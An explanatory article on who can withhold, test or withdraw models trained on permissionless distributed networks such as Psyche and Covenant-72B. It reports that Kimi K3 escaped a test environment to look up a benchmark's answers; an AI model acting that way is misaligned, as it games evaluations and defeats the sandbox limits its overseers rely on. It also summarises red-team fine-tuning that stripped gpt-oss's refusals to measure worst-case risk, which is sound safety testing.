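# Release decisions when model weights come from permissionless distributed training networks

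## What a release decision is and what a permissionless training network is

A release decision is a choice about who may use a trained AI model and in what form. Normally one company trains the model on machines it owns or rents, then decides whether to keep it private, sell access to it or publish it. Since about 2024, a handful of startups have instead been training models on computers that belong to many different owners and work together over the ordinary internet. Some of these networks are permissionless, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can join without approval. In most of them, the people supplying the computers also receive the model while it is still in training. The release decision therefore comes up much earlier than it would for a company training in private, and it is less clear who should make it.

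### Weights, checkpoints and why publication is final

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. For a large language model, the examples consist of trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model and alter it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and an intermediate checkpoint is one saved before training ends. An intermediate checkpoint is also a working model, though usually weaker than the final one.

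People can use a hosted model through a web page or a software interface without holding its weights. The model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can block an account, correct a fault or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has described what a developer gives up by allowing this. Downloaders can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and can use the same technique to remove its safeguards before sharing the result. They can also run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. The developer can't recall the model, because removing it from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, doesn't stop people who already have copies from sharing them by other means. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B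 model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

Users can get around the safeguards of hosted models too, for instance with cleverly worded prompts. NTIA also points out that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be legally required to take them down. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. Publishing a large model's weights therefore does not put it into use everywhere at once, but it does end the developer's ability to reverse the decision, which a company with a hosted service keeps.

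### The pre-release window

A developer usually trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and other faults, and considers the findings when deciding whether to release it. Release can happen in stages, first to a few outside testers, then to the public through a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights. According to NTIA, this staged access is meant to leave time for safety research and for the risks of one stage to become apparent before the next begins. Such research can take weeks or months, sometimes years.

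A release decision depends on the pre-release window, which is the time between when the weights first exist and when people outside the developer's control hold them. If a laboratory finishes training in January, opens a hosted service in February and publishes the weights in April, its window is three months long. The February launch does not close the window, because users of the service never hold the weights and the laboratory can still withdraw the model.

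In a training network, each new checkpoint opens a new window for deciding whether to release the weights. The window closes when the weights reach someone the developer cannot control, which may happen long before any public announcement. The developer can control an employee or a tester who has signed an agreement, but not the anonymous owner of a graphics card. If taking part requires receiving the full current weights, the window for that checkpoint closes once the network sends them to such an owner, whatever the developer later decides about a public download.

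The window also affects what evidence a decision can draw on. NTIA observed that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model may emerge only after its release. A developer who finds a problem within the window can still act on it.

### How distant computers train one model

In a data centre, thousands of processors work on the same model and exchange results after every training step, over connections far faster than anything in a home. The ordinary internet is too slow for this. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that a single uncompressed exchange for a model with billions of parameters (individual weights) would take tens of minutes over a residential line, whereas a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Distributed training methods therefore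 exchange less data, and do so less often. Kryś and colleagues estimate that such methods can reduce the traffic by up to a factor of 500. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by the startup Prime Intellect, the participating computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

The run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe shows how a round goes. Every participant begins with an identical copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps on its own share of the data, which comes to nearly 12 million tokens. It then works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point. This difference is as large as the model itself, so the participant's software compresses it: out of every 4,096 numbers it keeps the 64 largest, stores each of them in two bits, and carries what it dropped over into the next round. The result is more than 146 times smaller than a full exchange.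 Participants upload these updates to online storage, where a program called a validator tests a sample of them by checking whether the model predicts text better with the update than without it. The validator picks the updates that count, and every participant downloads them and applies the same correction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat{\Delta}_r$$

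Here θ is the weights, R is the number of selected participants, and the term with the hat is the compressed difference (old weights minus new) from participant r. The factor α sets the size of the correction and was 1 for most of the run. After the correction, all copies are identical again and the next round begins.

This is data-parallel training, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. Psyche, the network of the startup Nous Research, works on the same principle. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* likens Psyche's compression to that of a JPEG image, which keeps the strongest components and discards most of the rest. This method affects release decisions because participants need all the current weights to do the work, so each round puts a slightly better version of the model on each one's disk.

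Model-parallel training instead splits the model into parts, and each participant holds only one. Avraham and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research used it to train Pluralis-8B, which they divided into seven consecutive stages. Text enters at the first stage, where a computer does its share of the calculation and returns an intermediate result. A coordinating machine that holds no weights forwards this result to a computer holding the second stage, and the process repeats until the last stage, where the system measures the error. Corrections then travel back along the same route. Several computers hold copies of each stage, and they average 5% of their weights every 20 steps to keep the copies from drifting apart. A contributor who leaves such a run takes away only a fragment of the model, which cannot work alone.

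### Distributed, open to approved contributors, open to anyone

Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms for two kinds of multi-site training that writers on AI policy often treat as the same. They use "distributed" for training across several distant sites under one central organisation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show who could join a run. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which Lidin and colleagues class as whitelisted, meaning that Prime Intellect approved the participants.

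For release decisions, it is better to distinguish three degrees of openness. A run can be distributed across sites while one company owns or rents every machine. Using several sites then doesn't change the pre-release window, because no outsider receives the weights. A whitelisted run uses other people's computers, but only those approved by the run operator (the organisation that sets up the run). The operator knows who holds the weights and could, at least in principle, require participants to promise secrecy before joining. A permissionless run admits strangers, so the operator has no identified participants to hold to such a promise.

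Permissionless training networks can still set conditions for taking part. Covenant-72B required each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, and the validator decided in each round whose updates to use. Private owners could join Pluralis-8B, which accepted consumer graphics cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, as well as one data-centre model. But a central program that Pluralis operated, the Authorizer, checked each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, and admitted no more than about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 separate clients that asked to join, 208 got in, and nearly nine in ten of the rejected requests failed because the run was full. The joining guide, Pluralis' *Agora Client*, warns that machines outside North America routinely fail the test for network delay. The run was open in the sense that none of these rules depended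 on who applicants were or what they meant to do with the weights.

A permissionless network can still have someone in charge. Avraham and colleagues state that their run was not decentralised and needed specific Pluralis machines. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralised, though several projects were aiming for this.

### The main runs

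Two of the best-known runs, INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, were not permissionless. Nous wrote in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that computing power on the test network would be whitelisted at first and that open access would come over time, although it presents Psyche, the network used for Consilience, as one in which anyone can take part. An earlier Nous test in 2024, of a 15-billion-parameter model, ran on machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and three other suppliers of computing power.

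The table's sizes, token counts and terms of entry for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues' comparison, and the planned total for Consilience comes from Nous. The dates for the INTELLECT runs are when Prime Intellect announced their launch and release. The newest entry comes from *What is Agora?*, Pluralis' account of its runs.

| Run | Date | Size (parameters) | Training tokens | Who could join | When the weights became public |
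|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October to November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | At release, 29 November 2024 |
| INTELLECT-2 | April to May 2025 | 32 billion | Further training of an existing model | "Globally distributed" contributors; the label leaves approval open | At release, 11 May 2025 |
| Psyche Consilience | Ongoing in 2026, according to Lidin and colleagues | 40 billion | About 1.2 trillion of a planned 20 trillion | Approved participants | While the run was still going on |
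| Covenant-72B | Report published in 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the required hardware | Intermediate and final checkpoints, by the time of the 2026 report |
| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with the required hardware, about 60 at a time | Avraham and colleagues describe no release |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Pluralis's community of contributors | Pluralis mentions no release |

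Pluralis's own website gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B. The lower figure fits the run's other published numbers better, because 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each make roughly 500 billion. Pluralis-13B, the most recent run in the table, used about an eighth as much text as its predecessor. The company calls it a systems test of a changed design.

The other entries trained a base model, which only predicts text, from scratch. INTELLECT-2 was instead post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. It started from the existing model QwQ-32B, according to the online essay *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI*. When the starting weights are already public, a release decision can only concern what the new training adds.

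The latest models from both companies are weaker examples of open-network training than the companies' reputations suggest. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the November 2025 announcement of a 106-billion-parameter model, describes two months of post-training on a single cluster of 512 processors. This was ordinary centralised training with an ordinary pre-release window. By early June 2026, the company had announced no successor in the series on its blog. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, Nous still used its Psyche network for all of that model's post-training, on machines in several data centres linked by the open internet. The run therefore meets at least the first degree of openness, but the machines' locations don't show whether a stranger could have added one.

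Release decisions in these networks have so far been about models well behind the best of their time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Lidin and colleagues measured 24.2% for Consilience, which is no better than guessing, and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B reached 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and published in 2023.

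## How checkpoints become public while a model is still training

A data-parallel run that anyone can join cannot keep its weights secret. Anyone who joins partway through has to download the current model and keep that copy up to date for as long as they take part, because an update computed from last month's weights would mostly correct mistakes the model no longer makes.

A network may even penalise participants who let their copy lapse. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used, and a live run with it that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters. In every round, each participant sent a tiny sample of its weights, two from each block of numbers in the model. The validator compared the sample with its own copy:

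$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}}-\theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

Here N is the number of sampled weights, and θᵢ is one of them, first in the validator's copy and then in the participant's (the "peer"). α is the distance a weight moves in a single round, which was the same for every weight in this run. The score is therefore roughly the number of rounds separating the two copies. When it rose above 3, the validator lowered the participant's rating, which reduced the participant's share of the payments.

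Checking other people's work also requires the weights. Gauntlet's validator needs the whole model to test an update. In Psyche, participants recompute some of one another's results and check whether the answers are close enough, which only works if both sides started from almost the same weights. An operator who withheld the model from strangers would lose their labour and their help in catching bad work.

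The download is large but manageable for the kind of participant these runs attract. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, or about 145 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 500 megabits per second, the download speed that Lidin and colleagues assume for participants, it takes roughly 39 minutes. In Pluralis' Agora network, a newcomer downloads only its assigned stage of the model, according to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*.

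### Psyche's epoch cycle

Nous Research divides a Psyche run into epochs, blocks of, for example, 500 training steps. The run pauses between epochs so that computers can join or leave without disturbing the others. A contract on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, keeps the list of participants and moves the run from phase to phase. It stores records about the run, but the weights are transferred by other means.

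According to Nous Research, the coordinator holds the run in a waiting phase until a minimum number of computers has connected. In the warmup phase that follows, each computer downloads the model and loads it into memory. If a computer drops out and the number falls below the minimum, the run goes back to waiting.

Training then starts. The coordinator issues a random number, which each computer uses to work out which pieces of the data to train on. The computers calculate their updates, compress them and send them to one another. To save time, they begin the next step while the previous step's results are still in transit.

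In the witness phase, a few participants confirm that the others delivered their results. Each witness sends the coordinator a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether a given result arrived. The filter occasionally gives false positives but never false negatives, which Nous accepts because making and sending it takes little computation and bandwidth. If enough witnesses report, the run moves on to the next training step. It enters cooldown instead if the epoch is complete, too many participants have left or too few witnesses have reported.

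During cooldown, some participants save the model, and the run returns to waiting. After each epoch, a group of participants uploads the checkpoint to Hugging Face and sends its web address to the coordinator. Newcomers in the next warmup use that address to find the model, and anyone else can do the same because Solana is a public blockchain and Hugging Face is a public website. Publication is therefore a routine step in the training loop, and the cycle has no phase in which someone reviews a checkpoint and decides whether to release it.

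Newcomers can also get the weights without Hugging Face. A computer joining the run requests different layers of the model from several participants and assembles them. Nous reports that its networking software connects two computers directly in around 90% of cases and through a relay in the rest. If Hugging Face blocked a checkpoint, or if Nous stopped the uploads, newcomers could still get the complete model from participants. People outside the run would then have no page to download from, but there would also be no central list of downloads.

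Copies of a Psyche model differ slightly between computers because participants exchange only compressed results and never average their full weights. According to Nous, the differences are small enough to ignore in practice. Any participant's copy is therefore equally useful to an outsider.

Nous trained Consilience only on approved computers. It could in principle have required their owners to keep the weights secret for months before release, but it posted checkpoints publicly during the run. Approving participants keeps the weights private only if the operator also withholds the checkpoints, so a run limited to approved participants can still have public weights from its first weeks.

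### One round of Covenant-72B

Each Covenant-72B round lasted a little over 21 minutes. Participants had a fixed 20 minutes for their 30 local training steps, and everything else, from compressing the updates to applying the shared correction, took about 70 seconds on average. Lidin and colleagues allowed at most 20 updates to count in each round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update and the validator used 16.9. The seven or eight participants whose updates were left out in a typical round still needed the same weights as everyone else to compute them.

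Each participant uploaded its updates to its own storage bucket, a kind of online folder, at the company Cloudflare, rather than sending them to a central server. It posted the bucket's location and a key for reading it on the Bittensor blockchain, and the validator and the other participants read the updates directly from the bucket.

Written out, the compression on the computer of one participant, r, looks like this:

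$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)}-\theta_r^{(t,30)}$$

$$\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_r^{(t)}+\Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta e_r^{(t)}+\Delta_r^{(t)}-\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

θ with index t denotes the shared weights at the start of round t, and Δ is the difference between them and r's version after the local steps. The term e is the remainder carried over from earlier updates, and β, set at 0.95, shrinks it slightly each round. "Top-k" keeps the largest numbers, Q rounds them to two bits, and r uploads the result, Δ̂.

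Each participant then computes the new shared weights separately, subtracting α times the average of the R selected updates from the old shared weights. This step uses only the old shared weights, which every participant already has, and the selected files, which they all download from the same buckets. It doesn't use r's own version of the weights or r's remainder e, which are private. Lidin and colleagues also rescale the updates by their median size so that one abnormally large update cannot dominate, but this too depends only on the shared files. Everyone who does the calculation correctly therefore gets the same new weights. The next round starts from those weights, so the copies stay identical to the end of the run.

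The same reasoning shows that a person could follow the model without training anything. Adding up the corrections from round s to round T gives

$$\theta^{(T)} = \theta^{(s)}-\sum_{t=s}^{T-1}\frac{\alpha_t}{R_t}\sum_{r=1}^{R_t}\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Someone with one old checkpoint, the list of selected updates and the update files can therefore calculate every later version. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues used this to let late arrivals catch up. The network could save a full checkpoint only occasionally, and a newcomer would apply the stored corrections to bring it up to date. Those corrections were especially compact because they kept only the direction in which each weight should move. The reading keys for the buckets are on a public blockchain, so an onlooker who never registered could in principle calculate the later versions too, at least while the files remain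 in storage.

A newcomer still needs a first checkpoint to start from. On Bittensor, validators stake the network's tokens, which they risk losing if they behave dishonestly. The validator with the largest stake keeps the checkpoints for people who join late or whose copies have gone wrong. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the team behind the run, says that this validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, and that participants could then fall out of step. This makes one machine important to anyone who wants to join, and it also affects who could halt a run.

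The model trained for 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or some 91 days of continuous running. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants whose updates went into the model. The true number may be higher because they tracked only Bittensor identities, which can change owners. They describe no term that required participants to delete a version of the model after use.

### INTELLECT-2's weight broadcasts

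Outside contributors can end up with the weights even when they take no part in changing them. This happened in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program marks its answers, and the weights are adjusted to make successful answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers. Outsiders did this part, performing about 4.5 times as much computation as the central machines. The weights changed only on a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted.

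In its launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute hardware without needing permission. A contributor's software tested the machine and its connection, registered the machine on a blockchain-like ledger and waited for an invitation from a central program, the orchestrator. Jaghouar and colleagues describe checks on the equipment but none on the owner's identity.

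After each round of training, the central cluster sent the new weights to a set of relay servers in pieces, so contributors could start downloading before the last piece had arrived. The weights totaled 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone. Each contributor's machine assembled the pieces and calculated a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, to check that the file matched the cluster's version. It then answered mathematics and programming problems the system assigned at random and uploaded the answers. Once the cluster had 4,096 usable answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, it spent about 22 minutes on the next round of training.

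Contributors needed the exact model to generate answers. Their software had to send each answer with a proof computed from the model's internal values as it wrote the answer. Trusted validators repeated part of the calculation and rejected the answer if the values did not match, which would happen if someone had used a smaller, less precise or altered model. The penalty was expulsion from the run and loss of a deposit. The check protects training from cheating, but it also ensures that every honest contributor has an exact copy of the model.

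Prime Intellect restricted who could fetch the weights. Its relay servers answered only machines that were active in the run and could quickly block one that misbehaved. They also deleted all but the last five versions. Jaghouar and colleagues say these measures were meant to fend off attacks and save disk space. They considered letting contributors pass weights to one another but decided against it for security reasons. These measures don't limit what contributors can do with a copy once they have downloaded it. The contributor's software kept the weights in permanent storage so that restarting a task would not trigger another download.

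An operator might have time to inspect each version before sending it out, because training seems to tolerate some delay. Contributors always worked with weights that were at least two rounds old, since broadcasting them took time. In a preliminary test on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a delay of up to four rounds did not slow learning. At 22 minutes a round, however, four rounds last only about an hour and a half.

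INTELLECT-2 started from a public model, so the only new thing its broadcasts revealed was the improvement from training. But if the training is meant to add a new ability, that improvement may be what a developer would want to examine before release.

### Contributors' copies, public pages and announced releases

People can call a model's weights "public" at three different points. Contributors receive the weights as a normal part of training. At some point, someone posts a checkpoint for anyone to download. Finally, the developer may announce a release, presenting the model as finished and describing what it can do. Only the announcement resembles the release decision of a company that trains in private.

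| Run | Contributors have current weights | Anyone can download a checkpoint | Developer announces a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | From April 2025 | 11 May 2025 | 11 May 2025 |
| Consilience | From the start of the run in 2025 | During the run; latest checkpoint last changed on 14 August 2025 | No announcement in Nous's post on the next phase |
| Covenant-72B | From 12 September 2025 | First checkpoint in autumn 2025 | 2026 |

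INTELLECT-2 has the most complete dates. A blog note of 27 April, *Intellect-2* (2025), reported that training was over and that the checkpoints would follow. Prime Intellect published them two weeks later with *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), so for the general public there was a short pre-release window of the usual kind. Contributors may not have received the final version before then either, because nobody needed it to produce more answers. But they already had versions from a few rounds earlier, which would have been nearly as good.

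Covenant-72B passed through all three stages at well-separated times. Templar Research launched the run on 12 September 2025 and put the first checkpoint on Hugging Face while training continued. By the team's measurements, it did better on every test than the finished models from earlier large distributed runs. A second checkpoint followed at 420 billion tokens, well under half of the eventual total, and *Covenant72B*, the model's page at the time, said more would follow. The second checkpoint scored 47.5% on MMLU, about 20 points below the final model.

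Some of that gain came very late. For the last 90 rounds, Lidin and colleagues switched to better data, including instructions, code and mathematics. This data made up little more than 1% of the training text but raised the MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Results from an intermediate checkpoint can therefore understate what the finished model will do. They can also understate what other people could make the checkpoint itself do, since someone with enough computing power could give it a similar final stage of training without waiting for the official one.

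The team made the chat version, Covenant-72B-Chat, by training the finished base model offline on a further 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples. The network's design didn't require the team to share those weights before publication, so it could have tested the chat version for as long as it liked and then withheld it. But it could no longer withhold the base model, which others could use to make their own chat version.

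Consilience is unusual because its checkpoints were public although Nous never reached the release it had planned. Nous had intended to publish two finished versions, a raw one and one with final training on higher-quality data. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run in the past tense and turns to smaller experiments and other models. Lidin and colleagues still list the run as ongoing, but the checkpoint they tested had been trained on only 6% of the planned text. The closest thing to a decision to release this model was Nous's earlier choice of a training system that uploads a checkpoint every epoch.

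### What a publisher can take back

After a checkpoint is posted on a public page, the publisher or the hosting site can still delete the page or restrict access to it. For example, visitors to *Limbus*, a psychology model on Hugging Face, must log in, accept conditions and share contact details before they can access the files. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that duties should fall on whoever controls a given step. He says a repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on files and what limits it sets on access. These controls affect only future downloads, not copies people already have.

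Microsoft's WizardLM team published its WizardLM-2 models on Hugging Face in April 2024 and took them down about a day later, explaining that it had missed the toxicity test the company required before a release. Other users had already downloaded the files, and they uploaded copies to the same site. The team had the usual period before release in which to run the test, but overlooked it. A network that uploads checkpoints automatically has no such step, and its participants have copies of a checkpoint before its public page exists.

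Removing or restricting the model's page on one site also doesn't affect other sites. GitCode, a separate site for sharing code and models, has its own page for Covenant-72B with Lidin and colleagues' description and the same licence. To take the model off the public internet, someone would have to persuade each such site to remove it.

Licences give developers even less control. The developers of Covenant-72B published the intermediate checkpoints, the finished base model and the chat version under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. It lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work, including commercially, provided they pass on the licence and mark the files they have altered. Because the copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, developers who later found a dangerous ability could put future versions under stricter terms but could not require people to stop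 using the versions they already have. A licence that forbade certain uses would at least give them a legal claim against users they could identify. The Psyche Foundation, the non-profit whose Hugging Face account hosts Consilience, shows no licence terms in its list of models.

It is hard to tell how many copies of such a checkpoint exist. In October 2025, the Psyche Foundation's list on Hugging Face showed the figure 170k beside one Consilience checkpoint, the same one that Lidin and colleagues later tested. Hugging Face's counter covers roughly the past month and counts requests for particular files, often a small configuration file that programs read whenever they load a model, so the figure doesn't show how many people have a copy. A single server that restarts every hour could add hundreds of downloads, and a person who downloaded the model in the summer and kept it would not be counted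 in the October figure.

Other figures on the list are further evidence that most of the 170,000 downloads were automatic. Two other checkpoints from the same run had 332 and 4 downloads. The popular one had 25 likes, against 10 and 3 for the others, so people were more interested in it, but by far less than the difference in downloads, which was at least 500-fold. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 80 gigabytes, so 170,000 complete copies would have meant about 13.6 million gigabytes of traffic for a very weak model. Psyche's own software may account for some of the downloads, because computers that join a run can fetch the model from Hugging Face.

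The exact number of downloads matters little to whether a model can be withdrawn. Even a few dozen copies are more than a publisher could trace, and anyone with one of them could upload the model again. The chance that a given contributor would do so depends on how many contributors there are and what they have to gain.

Withdrawal is harder still while the run continues, because the network must keep distributing the weights to function. If Nous gated the Hugging Face page, newcomers to Psyche could get the model from other participants. If the Covenant team deleted its public checkpoints mid-run, the validator would still have to give latecomers a copy, and every existing participant would compute the next version about 21 minutes later. An operator who wanted to stop new versions from spreading would have to close the run to newcomers and then stop training.

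## What testing, staged access and withholding require, and what is lost without them

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it, release it in stages or decide to keep it private. Testing requires a model that stays the same long enough for someone to examine it. Staged access requires a period in which only the developer holds the weights, and withholding requires everyone who holds the weights to keep them private. When a network sends new weights to strangers every few minutes, some testing is still possible, but the developer cannot stage access to the base model or withhold it.

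### Testing what others could make of a model

A test result applies to the weights that the testers examined. If the weights have changed by the time the result arrives, someone has to argue that the new version behaves like the old one. Testers also need time and, for dangerous subjects, expertise that few people have. Open-weight models take even more work to test, because good behaviour at release is weak evidence of how a model will behave after others fine-tune it.

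OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of this kind before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report trying to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

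The researchers removed the model's refusals by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of them. The model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions and tasks, including finding errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden string. The model had a command line, security tools and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that carried the solutions.

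Removing the refusals changed the biology results considerably. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for the public scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the researchers' estimate of 20% for human experts. Testing only the public version would have missed this. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

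Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access.

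The model's scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose only slightly after fine-tuning for hacking, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any task in simulated computer networks without hints. The public version had never refused the hacking tasks, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

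OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss adds to what those models can already do. However, their training data was small and included no real-world cases of previously unknown software flaws, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

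The researchers worked with a near-final checkpoint, which they considered close enough to the finished model. Useful testing can therefore begin before training ends, provided the checkpoint resembles the finished model. The external comparison still leaves out two rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

Repeating such a study for the checkpoints of a training network would be harder. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring only targeted gains. An intermediate checkpoint of a base model has had no post-training, so an attacker's additional training could change it much more. A realistic test would have to include that training, and somebody would have to pay for it each time. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues report tests of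 general knowledge and reasoning, and for the chat version also some tests of mathematics and instruction-following, but they report no attempt to train the model for harmful use.

### Staged access: two Kimi releases

The Beijing company Moonshot AI staged the release of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 23 October 2026, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately in the company's apps and programming interface, and that the weights would follow by 4 November. The weights came out on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next morning that they were on Hugging Face.

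For those twelve days, Moonshot could see how people used the model, block accounts, and postpone the release of the weights if something went wrong. But it had announced the release date at launch, so postponing it would have broken a public promise.

The release of the previous model, Kimi K3, gives an idea of what outsiders can find out in a period as short as twelve days. Moonshot opened the hosted version on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published their joint findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

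The institutes asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop the attempts.

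This answer was partial because K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a selection of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from the V8 tasks alone. They report no test of a fine-tuned version. Moonshot published the weights anyway (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The eleven days Moonshot had planned were long enough for a quick test of hacking, but were due to end before this behaviour attracted attention.

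A permissionless data-parallel network has no controlled first stage of access to its base model. Contributors receive the weights before the public does, but the network admits them for their hardware rather than their skill at finding faults, and the operator can't take back their copies if they find one. The operator can still run a hosted version and learn from its users, but by then it is too late to delay releasing the weights in response.

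### Withholding

A company that decides against releasing a model has to prevent theft and leaks by its own staff. Moonshot trained a second version of K3.1 Pro to measure the effect of removing cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin reports that the version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. Moonshot could keep the more capable version private. OpenAI likewise withheld its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. If strangers had trained either company's withheld models in a data-parallel run, they would already have had copies.

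In a network, withholding depends on every person who holds the weights. Suppose there are n of them and each one independently keeps the file private with probability p. The chance that nobody leaks it is then

$$P(\text{no leak}) = p^{n}$$

About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round of Covenant-72B. If each independently had a 99% chance of not leaking the weights, the chance of no leak would be 79%. Over the whole run, updates from at least 70 participants went into the model, and with 70 holders the chance of no leak would be 49%. If each holder's chance of not leaking were 95%, these figures would drop to 29% and 3%.

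The assumption of independence is crude. Contributors with a shared financial interest in secrecy might all keep the weights private, and those who left early hold only old versions. But a participant who never leaks the weights can still run the model for any purpose, so the formula overstates how well withholding would work. Still, it shows that an operator needs much more than a trustworthy majority.

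### A fourteen-day test in a run with 21-minute rounds

Suppose testers take the current version of a model and need 14 days to reach a verdict, while the network finishes a round every m minutes. The number of newer versions that exist when the verdict arrives is

$$N = \frac{14 \times 24 \times 60}{m} = \frac{20{,}160}{m}$$

For Covenant-72B, m is roughly 21.2 and N is about 952. The table applies the same calculation to other lengths of test.

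| Length of test | Newer versions by the end | Share of the run's 6,190 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 68 | 1% |
| 7 days (from K3's hosted launch to the institutes' findings) | 476 | 8% |
| 14 days | 952 | 15% |
| 30 days | 2,041 | 33% |

These figures hold only if the run never pauses, but it took longer than the sum of its rounds. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described the model as still in training on 29 December 2025, 108 days after the launch. The true average was therefore at most about 800 versions a fortnight. Most of these reached only the participants, because the team posted public checkpoints far less often.

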